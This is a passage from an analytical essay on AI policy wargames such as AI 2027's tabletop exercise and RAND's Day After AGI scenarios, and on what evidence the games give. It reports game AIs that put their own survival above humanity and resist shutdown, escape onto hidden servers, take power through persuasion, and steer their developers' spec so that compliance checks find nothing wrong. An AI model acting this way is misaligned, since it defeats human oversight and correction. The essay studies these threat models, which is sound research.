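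This choice prevents players from testing several contested claims. Theft of AI research, which players of Intelligence Rising often chose, has already happened before this game starts, so the game provides no evidence about how likely it is. Players also cannot test whether an earlier treaty or better security would have changed the situation, although the Intelligence Rising facilitators found that endings tended to be best when governments acted early.

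The date is also earlier than the designers expect. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo (2026) gave mid-2028 as his median for an "automated coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Lifland's median was mid-2030. Both medians were more than a year earlier than in the previous update. On Lifland's estimate, the winner of the 2028 election would be the president facing this situation, so players who imitate the current administration might be imitating the wrong people.

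### What the team reports about the outcomes

The team says that every run is different, though there are always cyberattacks. Taiwan is sometimes invaded, and a few games have escalated to a third world war. The AI follows human intentions in some games and is misaligned in others. Sometimes the governments are "asleep at the wheel" and the leading company ends up with the power. According to the description of Win-Win's podcast interview *Daniel Kokotajlo*, games also commonly end with one person taking over the world.

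These summaries were written from memory, give no counts, and are less detailed than the published study of Intelligence Rising. The rules are also hard to find. When the team advertised for a developer in *Help the AI 2027 team make an online AGI wargame*, one interested reader asked whether a write-up of the exercise existed, because the summary on the AI 2027 website had "precious little mechanical information". Outsiders therefore depend mostly on what individual players publish. Some of those players are bound by the Chatham House Rule, which lets them repeat what they heard but not reveal who was there or who said it.

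### Playing something cleverer than yourself

Adler rolled dice for his AI character's values, while other runs draw the AI's goals from a distribution that includes aligned goals, misaligned goals and combinations of the two. The designers therefore do not have to decide in advance whether every AI is dangerous. The other players face the realistic problem of deciding how far to trust a system whose goals they cannot look up.

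The designers still choose the odds that the AI is misaligned, so the share of games with a misaligned AI is an assumption of the exercise. If four of a die's six faces stand for misaligned goals, the AI will be misaligned in about two thirds of games, whatever the players do. The players' choices can give some idea of what people do when they are unsure whether their AI is aligned.

Adler's roll went badly for the humans. His character was not evil, but if forced to choose, it was meant to put its own survival above what was right for humanity. An AI like this could cooperate for most of a game, because its goals would conflict with the humans' only when they wanted to shut it down or replace it. By then it might have become much more capable. As the rounds passed, Adler's character got better at everything, including training even more powerful AI systems.

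Adler expected his plans as the AI player to be worse than anything a real superintelligence would come up with. This biases the game towards the humans. If the AI player overlooks a way to escape, the human players may win a game they would have lost to a real superintelligence.

The obvious correction is to assume the AI can devise plans that nobody at the table can think of. A player might say that the AI's goal is to escape a secure data centre, and the facilitator might rule that something so capable would find a way. But this can bias the game the other way, because the AI may then succeed at things that no amount of intelligence would make possible. The ruling also depends on the disputed question of how much a superintelligence could do with limited time, money and access to the physical world.

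*Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity*, a blog post by one of the players, describes an exercise in Washington based on AI 2027, whose participants included well-known AI thinkers and former government officials. The AI went conspicuously rogue, which gave the humans a very clear warning. They shut AI down internationally and unplugged the servers, but this took a few months, and by the end a very capable AI was hiding on a handful of computers.

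The humans lost, but the players didn't play out the defeat. They discussed the final position and largely agreed that the AI would probably find a way to expand its power through hacking, manipulating people or something they would never think of. The game did produce a useful finding, that the shutdown took long enough for the AI to escape. But the conclusion that one escaped copy would be enough to defeat humanity came from the players' prior beliefs about superintelligence. A group with different beliefs could have reached the same position and declared a draw.

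The player who wrote about the game also noticed that the humans had made things harder for themselves by unplugging everything, which switched off every AI system that might have been able to compete with the escaped one. But keeping those systems running would have meant trusting them.

### Deciding to trust the AI

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, played in late 2024 and described the exercise in *AI 92 Behind the Curve*. His main lesson was that at some point the players decide to rely on the AIs and accept that everyone is doomed if the AIs turn out to be misaligned. He had expected the pull towards this decision, but found it even stronger than he had realised.

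Competition pushes leaders to rely on AI advice. Suppose a president's advisers need a week to analyse a Chinese proposal, while an AI system can do it in a minute and usually does it better. A president who refuses to use the system falls behind a rival who does. Once both sides depend on AI advice, neither can easily check it, because checking would take the week they were trying to save. Control can therefore pass to AI systems through a series of sensible steps, without any single decision to hand it over.

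A player in another run reached a similar conclusion, that an AI could in effect take over the world by persuasion quite early, when it was very good at persuading people but not yet superhuman. In that game, everyone with strategic influence needed an AI adviser once the systems passed a certain level, and the AIs exploited every conflict between humans to advance their own goals.

The same player described a less obvious route to danger through the AI's spec, the document that sets out how its developer wants it to behave. An AI might have bad values but still follow its spec and let people correct it. If it can influence the people who write the spec, they may change the document until it reflects the AI's values. The AI could then act on those values while following its spec, so a check on whether it follows the spec would find nothing wrong.

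In that run, one of the AI's goals was to follow the spec, so the players used the one that OpenAI has published. They read it as putting principles such as human rights first and obedience to the system prompt, the standing instructions an operator gives a model, second. During a power struggle inside an American AI company, it therefore mattered who physically controlled the computers and could write the prompt. The companies had also mainly tested for flagrantly bad actions, which this AI would not have taken because its goals included some ethical limits, so they missed that it was strongly power-seeking.

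How persuasive the AI is depends on the game's assumptions. Mowshowitz found that the outcome depended heavily on the order in which abilities appeared, and especially on when AI became superhumanly persuasive. One reader of his post suggested rolling dice for this too, so that different runs would explore different possibilities. The player who described takeover by persuasion was unsure whether real AIs would be as persuasive as the ones in these games. The format may exaggerate how persuasive AI would be, because the "AI" is a person in the same room who can talk to everybody, and the other players know that their game depends on dealing with that person.

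Mowshowitz also came to think that, if most futures would turn out well as long as nobody ruined them, people should worry about turning a win into a loss at least as much as about rescuing a bad position. When a position is bad, the players can try to turn it around or, if they realise they cannot win, to halt the game. The reader who suggested extra dice rolls added that people who were sure to lose could still try to avoid the worst ways of losing, such as ending up with AIs that are spiteful or inclined to fight each other.

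### A cautious Washington and a cautious Beijing

One player took part in two runs of the exercise that started from nearly opposite political premises. In the first, which the organisers called "Plan A", the US government was far more worried about AI and far more competent than the players expected the real government to be. It led an international agreement to pause AI for as long as possible, and the humans won easily.

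In the second run, "Optimal China", the Chinese government was the worried and competent one. It would accept neither human extinction nor American dominance through AI. The AI companies, the safety community and Europe behaved roughly as the players expected them to in reality. China could not get a pause, and the AIs won easily.

The player who took part in both attributed the difference to bargaining leverage. In "Plan A", the United States could refuse a deal and probably still win the race, at some risk of an AI takeover. China would lose the race without a deal, so it was willing to accept almost any agreement that gave it a share of the future. When China made a counterproposal, even economic partners such as Brazil would not support it, because they were afraid to oppose the United States.

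In "Optimal China", the Chinese government wanted a pause but was behind. It could do better safety research than the United States and put all its resources into closing the gap in computing power, but it had nothing to offer an American government and a leading company that did not care about the risk of a takeover.

Some invented numbers make the argument easier to follow. Suppose that the whole future is worth 100 points. If the race continues, there is a 30% chance that humans lose control and everyone gets nothing. If they keep control, the United States gets 90 points and China gets 10. A pause cuts the chance of losing control to 5%, and the two governments can agree on how to divide the future. The average results are:

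| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| No deal, the race continues | 63 | 7 |
| Pause, future divided 70 to 30 | 66.5 | 28.5 |
| Pause, future divided 90 to 10 | 85.5 | 9.5 |

A US government that believes these numbers should want a pause, and it can get one on very good terms, because China gains even from the 90 to 10 division. If the US government instead believes there is no risk, it values the race at 90 points, the same as a pause with the 90 to 10 division. It then gains nothing from China's best realistic offer, and even a small loss from waiting would make the pause look worse than the race.

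The example suggests that leverage is only part of the explanation. The United States was the stronger side in both runs, but it was the worried side only in "Plan A". If Washington had been as worried in "Optimal China", it would have had its own reasons to accept a Chinese proposal. On these numbers, a cautious China would do better to convince Washington that the risk is real than to improve the terms of its offer.

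Kokotajlo thought China could have played more boldly, especially by pressing for a deal early, although he agreed its position was difficult. He said he would like to try the premise again to see whether China could win. Part of the difficulty was that the game began only about nine months before superintelligence. With rounds of a few months each, China's players had perhaps three or four rounds to win over allies, negotiate and threaten. If the game had begun two years earlier, a cautious China might have had time to build more computing capacity or find more partners.

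In the "Optimal China" run, non-nuclear missile strikes destroyed data centres and with them much of the world's computing power. This made Taiwan even more important. If its chip factories had been adding 3% to the world's stock of computing power every month, for example, and the strikes destroyed two thirds of the stock, the same monthly output would now add 9%. The player pointed out that Taiwan could also become more important without any attack, if a much more efficient kind of AI needed a new type of chip.

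### Why the two runs cannot settle the cause

The two games differed in more than their premises, so their endings don't show that a cautious United States can save the world and a cautious China cannot. The AI's goals come from a random draw each time, and a power-seeking AI like the one in "Optimal China" is a harder opponent than an AI whose goals match the humans'. The people in each role may also have changed, some players had more experience by the second game, and the facilitator made different rulings. Any of these differences could have contributed to the different endings.

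Chance alone could also explain the pattern. If the humans had a 50% chance of winning any run, whichever government was cautious, two runs would produce a win in "Plan A" and a loss in "Optimal China" a quarter of the time. Luck would be a poor explanation if the organisers played each premise four times and the humans won every "Plan A" game and lost every "Optimal China" game, because that would happen by chance only once in 256 attempts.

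A proper test would use the same AI goals, starting position and rules for settling actions in every game, and change only which government was cautious. It would also need a version in which both governments were cautious and one in which neither was. At four hours and 8 to 14 players per game, even eight games would take between 256 and 448 hours of people's time, not counting preparation, and the players who know most about AI companies and governments have the least time to spare.

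The Washington game is another reason for caution about "Plan A". The humans in that game also achieved an international shutdown, but they still lost. They acted only after the AI had gone rogue, and the shutdown took months. Leverage matters less once an AI has escaped, because the AI is not a party to any agreement between governments. Together, the two games suggest that a pause may need to come before the first clear warning, when it is hardest to persuade anyone to accept one.

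"Plan A" also assumes a determined US government, which many people would consider the least likely step. The AI Futures Project later used the same name for a written scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. The team's announcement, AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, presents the scenario as a recommendation. Kokotajlo said in a Lawfare podcast that it "just sort of assumes the government does what we recommend". Because the game makes a similar assumption, players can explore whether China, the companies and the AI would go along with a determined US government, but the game cannot show how likely such a government is.

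### One AI player or a million AIs

The "Optimal China" run also prompted an argument about how many AIs the game should have. One person plays the AI, so it is natural to treat all AI systems as one character with one plan. A commenter objected that the goals of today's AI systems come largely from their prompts and the software around them, while the developer's spec acts more as a limit on those goals, so copies of the same model can have different goals. The commenter expected thousands or millions of equally intelligent AIs with separate goals, and thought one to four factions would be far too few.

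The game had tried to represent some of this. Its AI player had AIs with different system prompts, and they often came into conflict. In one phase the most advanced model was not available to the public, and a single AI with nearly half the world's computing power was far ahead of the rest. In another phase the public could use the most advanced systems too. The public's AIs did not change the outcome much, though one participant thought they could have if there had been a pause.

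The main defence of the design was that computing power is very unevenly distributed. The copies running in OpenAI's data centres had essentially the same prompt and worked together towards the company's goals. They made up about 20% of all AIs at the start and slightly more than 50% at one point. The five largest factions controlled about 90% of the world's computing power, money and access to powerful people. Millions of smaller AIs could cause trouble or raise the alarm but had little power.

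This defence works only if the copies in a large faction act together. Copies given the same prompt might cooperate closely, or they might compete for resources and report on each other. If they cooperate, one player can represent the whole faction fairly well. If they compete, an AI planning to seize power would have to hide its plans from other AIs as well as from humans, and a game with one AI player would make a takeover look easier than it is. The exercise cannot settle which is right, because the organisers have to decide how AIs behave towards each other before anyone can play them.

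### Fast rulings and creative plans

One participant in an AI Futures Project game wanted to trust that the simulation would respond accurately to creative strategies, but the results seemed to be limited by how much time the game master, or facilitator, had to improvise decisions. The participant made the same complaint about a shorter exercise with a similar format. They thought they had learned about as much from that exercise, which lasted an hour and a half, as from the AI Futures Project's game, which took more than six hours.

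If the facilitator keeps ten minutes of a 30-minute round for deciding results, and each of twelve players attempts one action, the facilitator has 50 seconds for each. That may be enough to judge a speech or a new budget, but it is very little time to judge a plan to sabotage a data centre with the help of an AI whose abilities nobody has measured.

Hurried rulings probably favour familiar plans. A facilitator who has run the game many times knows what usually happens when China threatens Taiwan or a company hides its progress from the government. An unusual proposal needs more thought, and the easiest ruling is that it has little effect. If players notice this, they will stop making unusual proposals, and later games will be more alike than they need to be. Intelligence Rising's limit of two policy actions per team eases the problem but restricts what players can try.

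The AI Futures Project has also considered running the exercise without a facilitator. *Help the AI 2027 team make an online AGI wargame* describes a plan for an online version in which language models could play the other characters, with the eventual aim of reaching millions of people. This version could be repeated far more often than a four-hour meeting. It would still need a way to judge unusual plans, and a language model acting as judge could make the same mistakes in every game.

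### How far the game and the text support each other

Kokotajlo helped to organise a war game about rapid AI progress in 2027 before AI 2027 was published. The host of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution took part in it at a conference in Berkeley in late 2024, and mentioned it in the introduction to the episode *Is an AI Arms Race Inevitable?*, several months before the scenario appeared.

The AI Futures Project says on its website that experience from "more than a dozen" exercises with hundreds of different people informed the scenario, while AI 2027 gives the number of exercises as roughly 25. Both can be true, but the higher figure fits better with hundreds of players, since 25 games of 8 to 14 people would have between 200 and 350 places. The count of more than 30 covers all runs of the exercise, and the team does not say how many took place after it finished writing.

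The team also does not explain which parts of the story came from the games. It says the games helped its own thinking about how AGI might go, which could mean anything from a plot twist that a player invented to a general sense of how quickly governments react. The link to the later scenario, AI 2040, is weaker still. Its announcement does not mention exercises as an input, although people have played a similar premise in the "Plan A" game.

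The scenario also influences the games. It supplies the starting position and the speed of AI progress, and a member of its team often decides what players' actions achieve. Some players had also helped with the text. The website thanks Adler and Mowshowitz for feedback on drafts. In *AI 2027 Dwarkesh's Podcast with Daniel Kokotajlo and Scott*, Mowshowitz said that he had played the game and offered some minor notes on the website before it was published.

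A reader should therefore not count an ending that appears in both the scenario and the games as two independent findings. Suppose someone starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that an AI race would end with humans losing control, and believes a careful scenario is three times as likely to end that way if the claim is true as if it is false. Reading a scenario with that ending moves them to 75%. An equally good, independent game with the same ending would then move them to 90%, while a game that only repeated the scenario's assumptions would leave them at 75%. The actual exercise falls somewhere between these cases, because real people make the decisions but the AI Futures Project's forecast determines much of what they have to decide about.

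An adaptation by another organisation helps only a little with this. In *AGI animals wargame*, Sentient Futures, which works on the welfare of animals and other sentient beings, describes playing the AI Futures Project's exercise once without changes and then writing its own scenario. In September 2025 it brought 19 leaders of the animal movement to Warsaw for a three-hour game in four rounds. The story began in January 2029, and the roles included governments, AI companies, meat producers, campaigners, donors and the media.

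The players set out to test strategies for helping animals, but the AI race came to dominate the game. An agreement to pause AI soon collapsed, and China began to stockpile food for war. Vegan employees at a large AI company went on strike over the use of its technology in animal farming. The strike worked until the organisers announced that American companies had developed AGI, which made the workers replaceable. The US government then ordered the company to fire them. In all of the group's runs, the United States and China escalated and were approaching a world war by the final turns.

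That is a more uniform result than the AI Futures Project reports from its own games, only a few of which reached a world war. One possible reason is that the roles listed for the Warsaw game do not include the AI. With nobody playing a system that could take power or offer a deal, the two governments were the most powerful actors, and a conflict between them was the natural ending. The organisers had also received early guidance from the AI Futures Project and kept its basic premise of a race between the two countries, so their result is not fully independent.

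The games are more informative where they depart from the text. The Washington players shut down far more than the one system that OpenBrain switches off in AI 2027's slowdown ending, and decided that they had still lost. Other runs have included an invasion of Taiwan or a single person taking charge of the world, and neither event occurs in AI 2027's endings. These results show that informed people can start from much the same assumptions as AI 2027 and reach different outcomes, but not how likely those outcomes are.

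## RAND's Day After AGI exercises: advising a president in a set crisis

In RAND's Day After AGI exercises, participants play senior officials who must advise the US president on a crisis that RAND's researchers wrote beforehand. The exercise ends once they have given their advice. Participants usually represent only one government, whereas in Intelligence Rising and the AI Futures Project's exercise, someone also plays China and responds to US moves.

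After RAND published its first report on the exercises in October 2025, Rich Girven of RAND counted 52 runs across nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player hours. At two hours a run, that is about 13 players per run. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games*, a web page that introduces the series, puts the total in the hundreds.

### Two hours, two briefings

RAND was using its "The Day After . . ." exercise format long before it applied the format to AGI. RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare* describes one such exercise, in which senior national security figures and people from the telecommunications industry worked through an invented crisis. RAND had already used the format to study nuclear proliferation.

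Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, explain how the AGI version works. Between ten and 16 people take part. They usually play the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in an emergency. The facilitator plays the National Security Advisor, who has called the meeting. A session goes like this:

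1. A specialist briefs the group on the crisis, using invented intelligence reports and public information, and answers questions.
2. The facilitator leads a discussion of what the United States should aim for, what it could do and what might follow. The committee's fictional staff have prepared some courses of action, and the group recommends a path to the president.
3. A second briefing moves the story on, usually for the worse, and the group discusses what to do now.
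4. The facilitator asks participants what they think of their first response in hindsight. Some groups also work backwards and consider what could have prevented the crisis.

The role-play is light. A participant playing the Treasury secretary, for example, should represent the Treasury's interests but need not stick to them or imitate any real secretary. The exercise is set 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise much like the present.

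Smith and colleagues think the effects of AGI are too uncertain for the US government to deal with them mainly in advance. They expect policy to develop through crises, so RAND designed the exercises to find out what officials would wish they had prepared. Because a session takes two hours and needs no preparation, RAND can repeat it with many different groups.

A dedicated notetaker records which issues the group debates and which capabilities and playbooks (ready-made crisis plans) it wants, including needs that the discussion only implies. RAND analysts who watched the sessions then use the notes from several runs to write the after-action report. These notes are a better record than the Intelligence Rising study had, since it relied heavily on the facilitators' memories, but outside readers see only the analysts' summary of them.

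### Why the exercises produce no branches

RAND writes both turns in advance, so the second does not depend on what the group advises in the first. Nobody plays the president who would accept or reject that advice, and nobody rules on whether a counterattack or a shutdown worked.

In RAND's exercise, unlike in a wargame, a group's recommendations don't change what happens next. For example, one group might blame China for a cyberattack and recommend sending warships towards Taiwan, while another suspects a runaway AI system and recommends calling Beijing. A week later in the story, both groups learn that a runaway AI system was responsible. The first group can then ask for China's help as if the ships had never sailed, whereas in a wargame it would have to ask while American warships were off China's coast.

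The exercises therefore show how several groups of informed people reason about the same crisis, but they don't generate different courses the crisis could take. A lawyer who presents one case to several mock juries similarly learns which facts sway people and where they disagree, but not what the defendant will do next. RAND also calls the exercises games, but they are not wargames in the sense used here.

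RAND's groups are easier to compare than those in Intelligence Rising because they face nearly the same facts, so the differences between them come mostly from the people and the way they talk. By the fourth turn of Intelligence Rising, every group is in a different world, and it is hard to tell whether two groups act differently because of who they are or because of what has happened to them. Comparisons between RAND's groups are still imperfect because Smith and colleagues made small changes to the scenario and the courses of action between runs.

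In these exercises, RAND invents only the crisis, and real people have to supply the arguments about how to respond. AI 2027, a written scenario, scripts both the crisis at OpenBrain and the committee's 6–4 vote about it.

The drawback of this format is that the groups' advice has no consequences in the exercise. A group that recommends a reckless strike faces no retaliation, and a group that waits too long gets the same second turn as every other group. Participants can still say in hindsight that their first response was a mistake.

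A set second turn can also take options away. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, used the Day After method with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France, who played members of a cabinet. In the first turn, criminals use FlowGPT, a fictional AI model, for large-scale cyberattacks. The government has some leverage over FlowGPT's developer because it has provided funding. In the second turn, a competitor offers an equally capable open-weight model, which anybody can download and run, with few safety measures. The government's leverage over the first developer is now of little use, however well the group used it in the first turn. The set turn makes officials think about a problem they might have preferred to avoid, but it cannot show whether an earlier decision would have prevented it.

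### Two Moonshots: two claims that nobody can check

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a scenario about a race to AGI. In the first turn, American intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American AI company has passed a performance threshold that it claims amounts to AGI, and it asks the US government for direct support.

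Participants had to decide how much to believe each claim. A 12-month target might reflect real technical progress or only political ambition, and a company that wants government money has a reason to overstate what its product can do. Predd and colleagues report that participants wanted the government to be able to understand advanced AI at home and abroad without depending on such claims. They also wanted a framework for working with the companies as the technology became more powerful.

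Much of the disagreement arose because participants meant different things by AGI. Smith and colleagues mention one common approach that defines AGI as technology that can do every intellectual task at least as well as a human, and another that emphasises that such a system could rapidly become superhuman. Under the first, a country that gets AGI three months after its rival may have lost three months. Under the second, the rival's system could be far ahead by then, and the country may never catch up.

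The definition therefore affected how much time participants thought they had. Those who believed that AGI would give its first owner a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, even though it would mean cutting short the government's normal procedures. They also took more seriously the options that would help American AI development but could destabilize relations with China in a crisis.

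Participants who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity tended to recommend speeding up American progress or obstructing China's. Those who emphasised the safety risks were willing to give up some of the American lead in exchange for an understanding with China that would protect people in the longer term.

Invented numbers show how two people could hear the same briefing and disagree. Suppose that if the United States accelerates, China has a 20% chance of getting AGI first, and there is a 15% chance of a catastrophe that costs 100 points. An understanding with Beijing raises China's chance of being first to 50% but lowers the chance of a catastrophe to 5%. The expected costs depend on how bad it would be for China to get there first:

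| If China being first costs | Accelerate | Reach an understanding |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 15 + 4 = 19 | 5 + 10 = 15 |
| 60 points | 15 + 12 = 27 | 5 + 30 = 35 |

Two people can agree on every probability and still favour different policies. One who expects a Chinese lead to fade within months might choose the lower figure and favour an understanding, while one who expects it to be permanent might choose the higher figure and favour acceleration. On these numbers, acceleration becomes the better choice above about 33 points.

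Participants wanted the government to be able to assess quickly whether a first-mover advantage would last. An agency could test what a company's system can do today, but it would struggle to predict whether a lead of a few months would become permanent. That depends on how fast the system improves, how quickly others copy it and what its owner does with it. Experts disagree about all three, and the staff of a new government office probably would too.

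Participants' existing policy views could also have shaped their judgements about AGI, although Predd and colleagues write as if those judgements led to the recommendations. Somebody who already favours a hard line on China, for example, may be more easily convinced that a first-mover advantage would last. To separate the two effects, RAND could ask participants for their views on China and AGI before the first briefing and compare these with their later recommendations.

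Participants who wanted faster American progress discussed what was holding AI companies back. They often favoured capital investment and looser energy regulation, and they considered giving the companies access to sensitive or even classified government data.

Advisers can recommend an understanding with China more easily in Two Moonshots than in the games of the previous sections, because the meeting ends before Beijing replies. In the earlier games, the other side could refuse a deal or cheat on it. Another RAND game, Tsunami, is about how states behave towards each other as AGI arrives. According to RAND's *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (2025), its purpose is to explore how advancing technology and global politics affect one another.

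### Robot Insurgency: first no culprit, then an AI

Smith and colleagues ran the Robot Insurgency scenario four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025, more than a year before AI agents carried out a real attack in July 2026. In the scenario, a huge cyberattack has hit autonomous vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power control systems across the United States, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible.

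All four groups discussed who the attacker might be, because each suspect called for a different response:

- If China was responsible, participants considered the attack an act of war. They wanted a forceful response that would also keep China from acting elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait.
- If terrorists were responsible, the United States might need a broad international coalition, preferably with China in it.
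- If an AI agent was acting on its own, the United States would need China's help at once to lock down networks and stop the agent from spreading.

The United States could hardly mobilise against China around Taiwan while asking it to cooperate closely. Participants therefore looked for "no-regret" measures that would make sense whoever was responsible. They suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating suspect data centres, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles.

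Even these measures could cause some regret. Isolating a data centre also cuts off the hospitals and businesses that rely on it, and participants admitted that they didn't know what side effects their emergency measures would have. They had a reason to wait because they didn't know who had attacked, but the possibility of another attack made them favour more aggressive action.

A week later in the story, the government learns that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through digital systems around the world and are taking control of factories. They do not communicate, and nobody knows their goals.

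The discussion of China changed most. In all four runs, participants now thought international cooperation, including with China, was vital, and they wished a back channel for this kind of emergency already existed. But they also asked for ways to deter China and other states from taking advantage while the United States was busy with the cyberattack.

All four groups wanted to attack the AI agents, but they weren't sure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating a single infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area. They also wanted to better understand what might motivate a rogue AI, partly so they could communicate with it. Some suggested writing rules of engagement for such an opponent in advance.

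In two runs, participants also discussed the public. At first they mostly wanted to prevent panic. Once they knew about the AI agents, some thought that civilians might have to help, perhaps even by destroying machines that could be dangerous. Others answered that vigilantes could wreck equipment the government needed, and participants did not resolve the disagreement in either run.

Smith and colleagues show how widely most of these themes came up:

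| Came up in | Questions and requests |
|---|---|
| All four runs | Who attacked; whether more attacks were coming; how to shut down selected machines; how to attack a rogue AI; backups for critical infrastructure; a back channel to China; AI for cyberdefence |
| Two runs | How the public would react and what to tell it; the security and civil rights problems of shutdown switches |
| One run | Communications that a rogue AI could not compromise |

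Participants doubted that the government could carry out the requested targeted shutdown, or that it knew which machines were vulnerable. It would need help from the companies that make and operate the machines, including some abroad. A rogue AI might also override a software shutdown switch, so some participants suggested building physical switches into the machines.

Many participants thought that by the second turn an effective response might be nearly impossible. The scenario's design strongly influenced this conclusion, since the research team deliberately emphasised the loss of control over AI and started the second turn after the agents had already spread around the world. The participants' doubts about the government deserve more weight than their guesses about the AI, because 17 of the 50 were current or former officials, and some of them knew from experience what their agencies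 could do at short notice.

Participants in RAND's exercises questioned whether the United States could coordinate a shutdown of dangerous machines even within its own borders. Their doubts make the international shutdown in the AI Futures Project's Washington game look optimistic.

### Cyber Surprise and the pressure to act first

In 2025, RAND ran six sessions of Cyber Surprise, an exercise in which the source of a series of cyberattacks remains unknown. *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, an article about the results published in the newsletter Faster, Please!, describes a scenario in which American intelligence discovers that China has built LING MAO, an AI system that finds and repairs weaknesses in software. As LING MAO starts work, American spies begin to lose their long-standing access to Chinese networks. Over the following week, cyberattacks hit American banks, manufacturers and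 telecommunications companies, and disrupt Taiwan just before a typhoon. The evidence points to Beijing, but a third party or an AI system beyond its operators' control could also be responsible.

Many participants wanted aggressive countermeasures. They suggested sabotaging LING MAO or using the remaining access to Chinese networks before it disappeared, and some raised the possibility of stealing the system. Several described the situation as "use-it-or-lose-it". They feared a lasting change in the balance of power and thought this could justify risking retaliation.

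Players of Intelligence Rising often reasoned similarly when a rival was about to reach the game's last level of AI. The same incentive affected RAND's participants, a different group that included some former senior national security officials, in a format with no dice and nothing to win. This makes it less likely that the urge to strike first comes only from Intelligence Rising's rules. But RAND built its scenario around a closing window, and nobody at the table could retaliate. The six sessions therefore support the claim that advisers are tempted to escalate when they face such a window. They offer little evidence on whether a president would agree, or whether the same advisers would keep their view once China responded.

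### A pandemic from an AI-designed virus

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises with 119 officials, analysts and other experts. In the scenario, somebody accidentally releases an AI-generated virus and causes a global pandemic, while several states and other groups race to get similar weapons.

Participants disagreed about whether AI only worsens existing biological threats or fundamentally changes them. They also debated whether to restrict AI models or focus on the people who might misuse them. Restricting models could slow science and business as well as attackers, while focusing on particular groups requires knowing who they are.

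Participants gave the highest priority to better biological surveillance and early warning. This resembles the no-regret measures in Robot Insurgency. Detecting an unusual outbreak early is useful whether the virus came from an AI model, a conventional laboratory or nature, so they could agree on this priority without settling their argument about AI.

### When the players were not officials

RAND later brought in more people from outside government. Its *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* covers 26 games played between April 2025 and May 2026, using the Economic Crisis and the Business and Civil Society scenarios. The players included business and civil society leaders, former officials and researchers from the United States, Europe and Asia.

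Players worried most about jobs, taxes and corporate power. In nearly every game, they warned that AGI could displace whole categories of workers faster than retraining or unemployment programmes could respond. They pointed out that income tax revenue would fall just as demand for public spending rose. They also thought a few companies might become powerful enough to resist oversight and capture the political process.

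Players in the economic games saw the AI companies more as rivals to the government and wanted playbooks for dealing with dominant firms, including through emergency intervention. Participants in Two Moonshots had considered how to help the companies with money, energy and data, and those in Robot Insurgency thought the government might need the companies' expertise.

The change in players may not be the only cause, because the scenarios had changed too, and people briefed on mass unemployment will talk more about jobs than people briefed on a cyberattack. RAND also combines results from the two scenarios and from quite different kinds of player. A clearer test would give Two Moonshots to trade union leaders and company executives, and the Economic Crisis scenario to former defence officials.

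Some concerns recurred even when the players and subject changed. Competition with China also came up in the economic games, where players feared that adopting AI faster would increase unrest at home and adopting it more slowly would leave the United States behind. They found no easy way to avoid both. RAND also recommends that governments build the capacity to evaluate advanced AI themselves instead of relying on what companies report. Participants in Two Moonshots and officials in the three European exercises had wanted something similar. This is probably the most robust request in the series, although several of the scenarios encourage it by making the government depend on what a company tells it.

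RAND's series also includes *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games*, which describes seven games in which China exploits Americans' anger about job losses and AI safety, then escalates to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the European Games* covers 17 games that were held in Europe or used European scenarios.

Societal Warfare presents the players' opinion as a finding. RAND writes that players "found" that hostile messages succeed because their audience already distrusts the government and AI companies, not because the messages are convincing. Nobody in the game was part of that audience. The scenario had already established that the campaign exploited Americans' grievances, and the players were explaining why it worked. They may well be right, but seven games of this kind cannot test their explanation.

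Readers can't simply add up the games in the different reports. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights On Artificial Intelligence Loss of Control Across Five Scenarios* also covers 26 games, and one of its five scenarios is Business and Civil Society, so the same session could appear in both that report and the one on economic effects. If two such reports reach the same conclusion, they may be partly summarising the same conversation.

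### What a reader can learn from a list of themes

Smith and colleagues mostly count the runs in which a theme came up. They do not publish transcripts or count how many people held each view. A concern that arose in all four Robot Insurgency runs could have come from four of the 50 participants or from all of them.

This can make a theme look more popular than it was. Smith and colleagues list as a key takeaway that many participants thought the United States would need secure communications and backup systems. They later report that backups came up in all four runs but secure communications in only one. The largest group had 14 people, so at most 14 of the 50 participants could have asked for secure communications.

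Counting votes would help, but less than the number of participants suggests. If 50 people answered a yes-or-no question separately and split evenly, the margin of error would be about 14 percentage points either way. But these participants first talked to each other in four groups. A former deputy secretary who argues well might persuade a whole room, which would make the effective sample size on some questions closer to four than to 50. RAND could reduce the problem by asking each participant for a private recommendation before and after the discussion, then publishing both sets of answers without names.

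The groups also differed in makeup, so counts for each run would help show whether a result depended on who took part. In the fourth run of Robot Insurgency, all 11 participants were current or former officials. In the third, nine of the 12 were junior analysts. All four groups asked for a back channel to China, so that request, at least, does not depend on a single kind of participant.

The missing numbers matter less if the exercises are meant to prepare people for a crisis than if they are meant to predict what Washington would do. Girven describes the goal as "not prediction but preparedness". If only one participant in 50 realises that a rogue AI might control the phone network, an emergency planner should still take note. But a forecaster needs to know how common each view is, and a list of themes is little help with that.

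The participants' lists are less useful for choosing between preparations. The exercises are designed to discover what people in a crisis wish they had, and participants have no budget, so they naturally ask for more information, plans and tools. A group that had to choose between backup systems for hospitals and a rapid AI analysis team would reveal more about its priorities than one that could ask for both.

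Girven also wants to use the series to learn how the quality of decisions changes as technology speeds up. The present format cannot measure this because good and bad advice lead to the same second briefing. RAND would need some other standard for telling them apart.

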